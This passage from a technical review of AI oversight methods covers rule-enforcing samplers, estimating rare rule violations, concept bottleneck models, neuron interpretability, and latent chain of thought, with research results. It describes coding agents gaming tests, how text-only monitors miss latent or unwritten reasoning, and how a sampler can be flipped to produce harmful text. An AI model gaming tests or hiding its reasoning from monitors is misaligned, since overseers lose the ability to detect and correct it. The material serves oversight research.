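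Loula and colleagues avoid that training by writing the checks as programs. They start from constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would immediately break a rule. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) notes that this method is widely used in commercial services, including OpenAI's. It can badly distort the distribution of replies. Suppose disclosure is strictly forbidden, and 1% of the replies that begin "Your account" avoid it. Under the exact target, only 3.8% of replies should begin that way. If the digits are simply blocked, 80% of replies still do, and most of those must continue with text to which the model gives low probability.

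Loula and colleagues correct for this in the weights. They also add slower checks, such as running an unfinished program to look for errors. The table compares the language model alone with two systems that use the same checks and ten drafts. One weights the drafts only when they are complete, and the other resamples them as they are being written.

| Task | Language model alone | Weighting at the end | SMC |
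|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring an agent's goal | 6.3% | 25.7% | 41.9% |
| Data science programs | 21.3% | 34.6% | 40.7% |
| Database queries | 53.1% | 61.8% | 62.0% |
| Drug-like molecules (score from 0 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

On three of the four tasks, SMC with a tenth as many drafts did at least as well as weighting the drafts at the end. The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, although the system also has to generate ten drafts instead of one. Resampling made little difference for database queries.

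*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lookahead without training a network. The language model writes several continuations of a draft, and their scores are averaged. To save computation, the method does this only for low-scoring drafts that resampling has duplicated. With Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, it solved 87.8% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 78.4% of the mathematics problems in MATH500. Both results were better than those from GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

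*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) to smaller models, using simpler yes-or-no constraints to control the grammar of their output. SMC may still need many drafts to converge, according to *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*.

### Estimating how often a model breaks a rule

An added energy function can also help measure how often a language model produces a given kind of reply. If the energy is zero for replies that disclose a password and infinite for all others, the normalising constant Z is the probability that the unmodified model discloses one. When disclosures are rare, a sampler that steers towards them and corrects for the steering can estimate this probability from far fewer replies than plain sampling needs.

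Zhao and colleagues tried this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, looking for stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) with learned lookahead gave tight upper and lower bounds on log Z. When the lookahead also guided the choice of each token, the bounds became tight with orders of magnitude fewer drafts.

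The gap between the bounds also shows how well the sampler is working. A small gap means the distribution of the steered output must be close to the target. This partly answers the objection that approximate sampling gives no guarantee. But the upper bound requires at least one exact sample from the target, which may be hard to get when the behaviour is rare. The bounds also depend on the scorer's definition of toxicity, which may differ from a person's.

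### What the energy protects against

An added energy function helps oversight because each rule is a separate component with its own weight, and the operator can log each rule's score for every reply. If the system starts rejecting useful answers, the operator can use the log to find which rule is responsible. The energy function may still be a neural network that nobody can interpret. In that case, the overseer knows which component contains the rule but has to test it to learn what it does.

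Steering can make the harmful outputs that a scorer misses more common. Suppose reply B spells out the account number in words, and the bank's detector recognises only digits. The penalty then applies only to A, and the probability of B rises from 30% to 57%. The overall disclosure rate is 62%, and more accurate sampling would not reduce it because the target distribution itself is wrong.

Searching through more replies can make the scorer's errors more harmful, because the lowest-energy reply among thousands may have a low score by mistake. Chanchu, Abdulsamad and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, say that best-of-N may suffer from this overoptimism, and that basic sequential Monte Carlo may put nearly all the weight on a few drafts. They studied diffusion language models, but both problems can arise with autoregressive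 ones. A softer penalty limits the damage by keeping the output closer to the original model's, but it also lets through more of the violations that the scorer correctly detects.

Attackers can use this method too. Zhao and colleagues point out that an attacker with the model's weights can turn a sampler for harmless text into one for harmful text by changing one sign.

### Instructions, fine-tuning and activation steering

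Operators can influence a reply with less computation than an added energy function requires. They can write an instruction in the prompt, fine-tune the model, or use activation steering. In activation steering, engineers add a fixed vector, such as one associated with politeness, to the model's internal activations as it generates text.

| Method | Extra work per reply | How to change a rule | What an overseer can check |
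|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A slightly longer prompt | Edit the text | The replies |
| Fine-tuning | None | Train again | The replies, and how far their probabilities have moved |
| Activation steering | Very little | Find another vector | The replies |
| Added energy | From a few drafts to thousands | Edit or replace the scorer | The replies, and each rule's score |

Instructions can express requirements that nobody has built a scorer for, but the model may not follow them. Activation steering acts on each token without checking the finished reply, so it works poorly for a rule such as "mention the deadline exactly once".

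Zhao and colleagues compared learned lookahead with two fine-tuning methods, PPO and DPG, by measuring the KL divergence of each method's output from the target. Lookahead came closest for negative product reviews, at 0.55 against 0.72 for DPG and 1.04 for PPO. PPO was slightly better for toxic stories, at 0.98 against 1.11, and DPG was clearly better for filling in missing text, at 13.3 against 23.9. The models were small, and the comparison used lookahead to choose tokens without resampling. These results give no general reason to prefer either approach on accuracy, so the choice depends more on how often the rules change and how many replies the operator must produce.

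The methods can also be combined. If an instruction reduced disclosures in the bank example from 80% to 5% of replies, two draws would both disclose the number only 0.25% of the time, so an energy function could catch most of the remaining cases with one extra draft. Similarly, Dai and Du show how to draw candidates from a fine-tuned model and correct their weights towards the original target, provided that the fine-tuned model can still produce every reply the target allows.

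### Whether a natively energy-based model would do better

Replacing the language model with an energy-based one would not change the target, because the language model already supplies an energy, −log p_LM(y | x), and the rules add to it in the same way. The replacement would help only if it found good replies with less computation. An autoregressive model is already strong in this respect because it can produce fluent, independent candidates without a slow sampler.

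The Energy-Based Transformer of Gladstone and colleagues would not obviously make this kind of steering easier. Its token energies do not add up to a meaningful score for a whole reply, so an operator would have to combine the added energy function with the model's normalised token probabilities, as with an ordinary transformer.

A native energy model is more useful when acceptable answers are rare and each rule concerns only a small part of the answer. Dai and Du describe an experiment that trained energies on single constraints, such as the rule that two connected points in a graph must have different colours, then added them together to solve whole problems, including ones larger than any in training. On most of the benchmarks, the combined energies beat solvers trained end to end. But the sums can have misleading low points, so the system needs a population of candidates, much like SMC.

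Rules for ordinary language rarely divide so neatly. COLD decoding already uses gradients to search over whole texts, and it met requirements better, but its writing was less fluent and it took a long time to run. For an overseer who wants enforceable rules on text today, the evidence better supports using an autoregressive model with a separate scorer and a strict final check. To be a better choice, a native energy model would need to find acceptable replies with less total computation than that combination, using the same scorer.

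## Concept bottleneck models and other latent variables meant to be read

An overseer can read the posterior of an explicit latent variable, but that probability is of little use if nobody knows what the variable stands for. Training on text alone does not guarantee that a latent variable has a recognisable meaning, or even that the model uses it. The most direct remedy is to train named concepts into the model, which requires labels and somewhat restricts the design. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well people can interpret an ordinary transformer after training. Several groups reported in late 2026 that such interpretation is easier than most researchers had thought.

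### Why data alone cannot name a latent variable

A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates corresponds to one factor behind the data, such as the tone of a text or its topic. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that unsupervised learning cannot find such coordinates without assumptions about both the model and the data.

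A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose two independent latent variables describe customers' emails, z₁ for how angry the email is and z₂ for how urgent. Both have the standard bell-shaped prior, so their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2) and depends only on the distance from the origin. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The new variables *a* and *b* are also independent and have the same prior. A second model could use *a* and *b* as its latents, turn the axes back inside its decoder, and write emails exactly as the first model does. Both models give every email the same probability, so no amount of data can distinguish them. But an operator who raises *a* by 1 makes the emails both angrier and more urgent, by 0.71 each. An email that is angry but not urgent, at (2, 0) in the first model, is at (1.41, 1.41) in the second.

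The theorem covers any prior with a density in which the coordinates are independent, not only bell-shaped ones. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), explains that an equivalent model always exists in which changing one of the original coordinates changes all of the new ones. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the task may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a well-chosen model can exploit. In Locatello and colleagues' experiments, however, it seemed impossible to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. An overseer who needs labels to find a meaningful latent variable could use the same labels to train a probe on an ordinary model.

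### Posterior collapse

A latent variable can also end up with no meaning at all. The ELBO rewards a model for using z only if z makes the text easier to predict, and an autoregressive decoder can in principle represent any distribution over texts without it. If the decoder ignores z, then p(x | z) = p(x), and

ELBO = log p(x) − KL(q(z | x), p(z))

The encoder then does best by returning the prior for every text, which makes the KL term zero. Researchers call this posterior collapse.

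In the earlier example of a coding agent, 22% of changes edit the test file, and z marks the changes that game the tests. If a decoder ignores z and always gives an edit a probability of 0.22, the ELBO for an edit is −1.514. The model with a meaningful z reaches −1.514 only if its encoder is perfect, and it reached −1.585 with the 50–50 encoder. Training can therefore favour the model that ignores z, and a reviewer of that model would read 0.30, the prior probability of gaming, for every code change.

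Engineers can detect complete collapse by checking whether the average KL term is close to zero. A larger KL term shows that the latent variable carries information about the text, but not what that information is.

### Language models with unlabelled latents

Two designs from 2025 avoid collapse without naming their latents. In *Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues limit the decoder to a short window of recent tokens, so information from further back has to pass through a set of latent vectors. The system fits these vectors to each passage by gradient steps. They have an explicit prior, unlike the continuous reasoning states of most latent chain-of-thought models. The vectors help the model predict text, but the prior is the same bell-shaped one as in the email example, so it doesn't give any individual coordinate a meaning.

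François Fleuret's *The Free Transformer* adds a latent variable halfway through the network, chosen at random from 65,536 values at each token. Training does not penalise a small amount of information in the latent, typically around half a bit per token, so the penalty does not push the encoder all the way back to the prior. The addition requires 3–4% more compute and improved results on several coding and mathematics benchmarks.

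Fleuret tested what the latent encoded by using artificial strings of underscores, with a block of repeated letters at a random position and some characters replaced by noise. With a small allowance, the latent encoded the block's position. With a larger one, it also encoded the noise. With a very large one, it encoded the whole string, and the model could no longer generate correctly. Fleuret could interpret these latents because the strings had only two hidden factors, both known in advance. In ordinary text, the latent could use the same allowance to encode any feature that helps prediction.

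### Forcing predictions through named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, engineers use labels to train each unit in one layer to match a named concept. A linear layer then computes the output from those units. Each concept's contribution to the output is its activation times a weight, so a person can read the contribution directly and remove it by setting the activation to zero.

A concept bottleneck is a readable hidden layer rather than a full latent-variable model, because its activations, like those of any ordinary network, have no posterior. An activation of 0.8 for "games the tests" would at best predict how the labeller would mark the text.

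In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) first built such models for text classification. They asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, and got 208 to 476 concepts per dataset. A separate embedding model, which turns text into vectors, scored how similar each concept was to each training text. They trained the concept layer to match these scores and then fitted a linear layer with few nonzero weights. Scoring the largest datasets took about 1.6 hours, whereas labeling 1,000 texts per dataset with a language model took 8.8 hours.

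The resulting classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary ones. On Yelp reviews, the concept model reached 98.1% and a fine-tuned RoBERTa 97.8%. Without a correction step in training, the concept model reached only 93.1%. The correction sets a concept's training score to zero whenever the concept belongs to a different class from the text. If a review labelled positive contains a complaint about the price, the training score for "overpriced" becomes zero despite the complaint. Any concept with a nonzero training score therefore reveals the correct class, so the correction trains the units to indicate the class as well as the concepts they are named after.

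The units still had much of their intended meaning. Human raters scored how well the concepts matched the texts that most activated them at 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier approach. When the researchers removed the "overpriced" concept from the classifier, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate model classified 79% of those reviews as containing complaints about prices. A manager who considered price complaints unfair to some restaurants could make this change without retraining.

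### What the concepts leave out

Generating text takes far more information than any list of concepts holds, so Sun and colleagues added a second layer of unlabelled units beside the concept layer. The output layer receives input from both. The model may learn to rely on the unlabelled units, and the named ones may then stop affecting the output.

To keep concept information out of the unlabelled units, the researchers trained a classifier to recover the concepts from those units, while training the units to make the classifier fail. They built the models from Llama 3 8B and used the datasets' own labels as concepts. To test steering, they set the unit for one concept to 100 and the others to zero, generated text, and had another classifier judge whether the text matched the concept.

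| Dataset | Concepts | Steering success | Success without adversarial training | Perplexity of generated text | Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News | 4 | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

Without the adversarial training, the named units still predicted a text's concept almost as accurately, but changing them had much less effect on the model's output. Accurate concept detection is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the concept.

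Sun and colleagues consider the perplexities similar, since disfluent text can reach about 500, but on Yelp reviews perplexity nearly doubled. The researchers did not try to steer the ordinary model, which an operator could do with a short instruction, so we cannot tell from the table how much control the concept layer adds. They also built a chatbot with four named units, two to detect benign and harmful requests and two to steer the response. It classified 99.96% of test requests correctly, and steering worked 91% of the time.

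### Steerling-8B and its 33,732 labels

In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a much larger system with eight billion parameters. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in several masked tokens of a block at once. Its designers had to label its training data from scratch because no suitable library of concepts existed.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the company created concept labels and applied them to text. A language model first wrote about 500 million descriptive tags for 44 million short chunks of text. The company grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 labels. It then trained a smaller model to apply the labels to about 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens. About 33,600 of the labels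 describe content, 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups and only 8 concern alignment.

The labels become noisier during this process. A language model judge rated the relevance of the original concepts 3.50 out of 5 on average, and that of the concepts applied by the smaller model 2.94. Each label also covers a whole chunk, so training requires a concept to be active somewhere in the chunk but does not specify the token. The model has to learn the location.

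Guide Labs tested whether people recognise the concepts by showing them only the words most typical of texts with a given label. Annotators said the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and found them incoherent in 17%. In a second test with 34 concepts, other annotators rated how well possible names fitted the words. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72. This is good evidence that the names describe the labelled text, but it does not test whether the model's internal unit with a given name responds to what that name describes.

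The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer. It splits the internal state h at each token into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

Each concept has its own vector, and the module adds up these vectors, weighted by the concepts' activations. The unknown concepts have no labels and greatly outnumber the known ones. The residual is whatever the concepts don't account for.

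The output layer is linear, so the score of every possible next token splits the same way. Suppose the word "verdict" has a score of 4.0, of which 1.5 comes from "criminal trials", 0.5 from other known concepts, 1.2 from unknown concepts and 0.8 from the residual. If an operator sets "criminal trials" to zero and keeps the rest fixed, the score falls to exactly 2.5. Compared with a word the concept does not affect, "verdict" becomes about 4.5 times less likely.

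This exactness doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful. Because the residual is defined as the remainder, the parts would add up just as exactly if the concept vectors were random. The decomposition's value depends on how much of the prediction the known concepts carry and whether their names are right. Guide Labs trains the model to rely on the known concepts by randomly dropping the residual, and to keep their names accurate by penalising mismatches with the labels. It reports that as compute increases, the model predicts concepts more accurately and relies less on the residual.

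The unlabelled concepts were also partly readable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes units for British spelling, typographic errors and broken Unicode, and one that responded to "you" in six languages. People had to find and name these after training, as they would with an ordinary model.

### What the concept module costs

The module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and Guide Labs expects its share to fall below 1% in the largest models. The full model scored within about 10% of the average of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, reports that those models were trained on 2 to 7 times as much data. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the concepts on performance, because Steerling-8B also uses diffusion, unlike most of the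 other models.

The company's smaller experiments, which compared autoregressive and diffusion models with and without the concept module over three orders of magnitude of compute, are more informative. Guide Labs describes the module's penalty as a small, fixed offset in the scaling exponents and concludes that it does not grow with scale. If the offset affects how fast the loss falls, the factor by which the module increases the compute needed to reach a given loss would still grow, though slowly. With an exponent 2% lower, it would rise by about 5% for every tenfold increase in compute. Even so, the results make it unlikely that readable concepts of this kind greatly reduce capability.

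For oversight, the main promised benefit is that developers can correct a model without retraining it. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) begins with a prompt that leads the model to write instructions for explosive devices. The company identifies the concepts that contributed to the output, finds similar training documents, and suppresses those concepts when the model generates again. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues that such edits combine more predictably than edits to an ordinary model, where changing two directions at once may not produce the sum of their effects. In Steerling-8B, the effects on the next token's scores add up, but the effects on a whole answer may not, because each new token changes the text from which the model computes its later concepts.

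### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a named unit carries information not covered by its name. Suppose a model's "sports" unit is at 0.9 for articles about men's matches and 0.8 for articles about women's matches. The unit's value can then carry information about the players' gender into later layers. Guide Labs uses a similar example and points out that the unit's numerical contribution would still be correct. An overseer would know exactly how much "sports" influenced the output without knowing that gender had influenced it.

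An overseer can measure this leakage in two simple ways. The first is to replace the activations with yes-or-no labels and see how much accuracy falls, since the lost accuracy must have come from information beyond the labels. In the example, both 0.9 and 0.8 would become 1, and the information about gender would disappear. The second is to train a classifier to predict gender from the "sports" activation, using only articles about sport. The unit leaks if the classifier does better than chance.

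Leakage is harder to rule out when a prediction uses many concepts, because hundreds of slightly inaccurate activations can together encode a lot of unrelated information. Sun and colleagues mention that image classification researchers use the number of effective concepts to control leakage and compare models fairly. A model that stays accurate with five concepts per decision leaves less room for hidden information than one that needs 200.

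Information about a concept can also spread into the unlabelled part of the model, so that setting the named unit to zero does not remove the concept. Sun and colleagues' adversarial classifier tests for this during training, but it is linear, and a more complex classifier might still recover a concept that it misses. In Steerling-8B, this can be checked by suppressing a known concept and seeing whether the unknown concepts and the residual still produce it.

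A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, compares the system to a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder attached to the end. Its author warns that training the units to match labels could make the model look interpretable even though the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. That claim is too strong, because the output layer adds the concept vectors directly into the scores. A weaker version of the objection is harder to answer, because the transformer layers before the module do most of the computation and remain as opaque as in any other model. A coding agent could decide in those layers to game the tests, and the concept module would show only what affects the next few tokens, perhaps "Python" and "unit testing".

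### Sparse autoencoders as latent-variable models

An overseer can also fit latent variables to an ordinary transformer after training. A sparse autoencoder represents an activation vector h as a sum of learned feature vectors, with most of the weights at zero. If D holds the feature vectors and z the weights, which are never negative, a common version minimises

(squared distance between h and Dz) + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

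where λ sets the strength of the preference for few active features. The same formula follows from a latent-variable model in which the prior favours values of z near zero and h equals Dz plus bell-shaped noise. Minimising it gives the single most probable z. The autoencoder therefore infers latent causes of the activations, though it returns one estimate and no posterior.

The preference for few features is one of the assumptions that Locatello and colleagues showed to be necessary. In the email example, a 45-degree rotation turns the latent state (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71) and raises its penalty from 1 to 1.41. If most real emails have only one active factor, the penalty favours the original axes.

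In practice, this assumption has not made the features fully reliable. Guide Labs acknowledges that sparse autoencoders have found features for emotional states and safety-relevant behaviour. But it cites research in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features, and random baselines did as well as trained autoencoders on some common tests. Sparse autoencoders also miss part of the original computation. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing a layer's activations with a leading autoencoder's reconstruction left a language model predicting only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

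Built-in concepts avoid some of these problems because their names stay the same from one training run to the next and the model makes its predictions with them. These advantages are clearest in comparison with a sparse autoencoder, and less clear if the model's own neurons are already readable.

### Late-2026 findings on individual neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons, the individual units in a transformer's layers, seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, since many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Results from 2026 challenge this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explaining a model's behaviour takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional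 Neuron Groups* (2026) built features from groups of neurons that activate together, and these steered models better than autoencoder features did.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire considers positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and warns that the exact figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes.

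Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests whether people can use such descriptions. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that activates only some of its parts for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations studied raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activate that neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

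That accuracy may not be enough for monitoring rare events. Suppose a neuron for some dangerous topic activates on 1% of passages, and predictions based on its description are wrong for 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. Only about 16% of the passages predicted to activate the neuron would then do so. An overseer can avoid this problem by reading the neuron's activation directly, but still has to trust that the description covers the neuron's other uses. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated roles.

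*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

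Readable neurons do not make a whole model easy to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to the Goodfire work, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many as the smallest. Even the model that Tigges and colleagues studied has 320 remaining activations per layer for each token, so an auditor of a 1,000-token answer would face 320,000 per layer. Software can summarise them, but the overseer then has to trust the summary.

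### Built-in concepts against this baseline

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without training anything. These neurons were usually better at picking out harmful text than a search for keywords or similar passages, but worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models.

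Much of what a concept bottleneck offers is therefore available in a model that nobody designed to be readable. Every transformer has neurons, including in its middle layers, which a concept module at the end of the network does not expose. An overseer can also search the neurons for a new problem when it arises. If the eight alignment labels in Steerling-8B do not include gaming tests, the overseer has to either search the unlabelled concepts, much as one would search the neurons of an ordinary model, or label new data and retrain.

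Overseers increasingly need some way to read models' internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. In response, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to decompose models completely towards monitoring them and investigating specific incidents. For that work, detecting particular kinds of misbehaviour is more important than accounting exactly for every next-token score.

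Built-in concepts still have one clear advantage in that their names and contributions to the output are fixed by design. To show that this improves detection, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in the concept module and give both the same labels. One model would use the labels to train its concept units, and the other would use them to train a probe on its middle layers. The bottleneck would be worth adding if it caught more misbehaviour than the probe at the same rate of false alarms, or if suppressing its concepts prevented a larger number of harmful outputs with less damage to useful ones.

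## Latent chain of thought and looped transformers

Concept units are readable because engineers label them and build them into the model. An overseer can read a written chain of thought without any such design, because a language model has to write down intermediate steps to solve hard problems. Two newer designs do some of this work in vectors instead of text. Latent chain of thought replaces the written steps, and looped transformers do more computation before producing each token.

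### Why written reasoning helps an overseer

A transformer can do only a limited amount of sequential work per token, because each token passes through a fixed number of layers. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model gets past this limit by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back as input. This text is part of the calculation, and a person or a second model can check it for signs of misbehaviour.

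For example, a monitor may not be able to tell from an edit to a test file alone whether a coding agent is gaming the tests. It would have much better evidence if the agent had first written that changing the test would be quicker than fixing the bug.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that chain-of-thought monitoring outperforms action-only monitoring in practical settings and that longer chains are typically easier to monitor. This advantage depends on how developers train and build their models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) says it may be fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

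A monitor can misjudge a model's reasoning even when that reasoning is readable. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave three language-model judges models' analyses of possible security flaws, along with the code and the correct answers. For DeepSeek-14B, the judges' combined verdict was exactly right 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models, the judges marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

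The reasoning seemed somewhat connected to the model's computation. When the researchers removed a direction associated with identifying a vulnerability from the activations, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. In a second experiment, a monitor could tell when an appeal to authority had changed a model's answer, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. A test of chain-of-thought monitoring therefore needs an answer-only baseline to show what the reasoning adds.

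### How CODI and SIM-CoT replace the text

With written reasoning, a model that receives a prompt x samples a chain of tokens c and then an answer y:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

Latent chain of thought replaces c with a short series of vectors, z₁, z₂ and so on. At each step, the model feeds the vector from its final layer back in as the next input, sometimes after a further transformation, instead of choosing a token. It then writes the answer in tokens, so the answer is still autoregressive.

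The "latent" vectors in latent chain of thought are ordinary hidden activations. The prompt determines them, and they have no prior or posterior. A written chain of thought is closer to an explicit latent variable, because the model assigns a probability to each chain it might write.

CODI trains one language model as both teacher and student. The teacher learns to write worked steps and an answer, and the student learns to give the answer after producing a series of latent vectors. A third loss term pulls the student's internal state just before the answer towards the teacher's. This term constrains the combined effect of the vectors but not what each one represents.

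SIM-CoT adds a decoder that learns to reconstruct each written reasoning step from the corresponding vector. An overseer can later use the decoder to turn the vectors into text. The approach resembles labelling the units of a concept bottleneck, except that each label is a whole reasoning step.

For example, a model might be asked how many days it takes to write three 400-page books at 20 pages a day. A model with written reasoning produces 3 × 400 = 1,200 and 1,200 / 20 = 60 before giving the answer. CODI and SIM-CoT print only the answer, so their ordinary output contains none of the working for a monitor to read.

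### How looped transformers add depth

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times per token with the same weights. Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which passes each token through 22 transformer blocks twice. It therefore has the depth of a 44-block model but stores the weights of only 22 blocks. It still needs as much computation as a model with 44 separate blocks, and as much memory for the attention data of earlier tokens.

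Looping can still make training more efficient. Raschka describes SMELT, a September 2026 study that compared looped and conventional models with about the same computation per token and the same total parameters, excluding embeddings. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8–18% less training compute to reach the same loss. This gain is modest, but it would give developers a reason to use looping even if they had no interest in hiding the model's reasoning.

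Looped models can write a chain of thought in text. They produce a token after each set of loops, so the number of loops limits how much sequential computation they can do before producing something readable. In latent chain of thought, the result of each full pass through the network is fed into the next pass as a vector, without being turned into text. With six vectors and 16 layers, the longest hidden calculation before the answer is about 112 layers, compared with 16 for a model that answers immediately.

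Researchers call the length of this hidden calculation opaque serial depth. The earlier comparison between DiffusionGemma and an autoregressive model used this measure. The safety organisation Redwood Research favours tracking a version of it because people can calculate it from a planned design before training. Redwood recommends using it alongside tests of behaviour, since it gives an upper limit on hidden reasoning but does not show how well a model uses the available depth.

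Raschka also describes a design that falls between the two, the Full-bandwidth transformer, which feeds forward both the chosen token and the previous position's final vector. In a one-billion-parameter model, this shortened the reasoning on mathematics problems without reducing accuracy, but the effect disappeared after instruction tuning. An overseer therefore cannot tell from a model's architecture alone how much it will write.

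### Detecting reliance on a hint

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (August 2026), Ferreira, Aziz and Titov compared written and latent reasoning using four versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about one billion parameters. One version answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, and the other two used CODI and SIM-CoT respectively, each with six latent vectors. The tasks were school mathematics and multiple-choice questions about common sense.

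The monitor had to detect whether a model had relied on a hint, which was a sentence in which the user suggested an answer. The researchers asked each question with and without the hint. A model counted as relying on it if it gave the suggested answer only when the hint was present. The suggested answer was always correct in this test. A wrong suggestion would usually have let the monitor detect reliance from the answer alone, because the models rarely reached the same wrong answer without the hint.

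Some of the original models did not use the hints. On mathematics, adding the correct answer to the prompt lowered CODI's accuracy from 55.5% to 30.7%. The researchers therefore fine-tuned every version to use hints and saved copies at several stages to compare models that relied on hints at different rates. By the end, every version scored above 90% with hints, while accuracy without hints had barely changed.

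Each monitor received only the run with the hint. The simplest one flagged every answer that matched the hint. Others were language models that read the visible text, either prompted with instructions or fine-tuned on labelled examples. A probe read the model's activations at the answer.

The table shows accuracy before the hint training, and the AUROC of the fine-tuned text monitor and the probe. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first AUROC in each cell is for the dataset the monitor was trained for and is calculated from the reported change. The second is for a different dataset of the same kind.

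| Reasoning | Maths accuracy | Text monitor, maths | Probe, maths | Question accuracy | Text monitor, questions | Probe, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.90 | 68.3% | 0.71, 0.67 | 0.94, 0.88 |
| Written | 61.9% | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.91, 0.91 | 62.9% | 0.68, 0.64 | 0.81, 0.76 |
| CODI | 55.5% | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.90, 0.87 | 66.4% | 0.78, 0.64 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.1% | 0.81, 0.78 | 0.90, 0.85 | 64.4% | 0.79, 0.62 | 0.78, 0.53 |

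In mathematics, latent reasoning was about six percentage points less accurate than written reasoning. It also made the text monitor less accurate, as expected when the text contains only an answer. The probe did about equally well on all four versions, so an overseer with access to activations could make up for the missing text.

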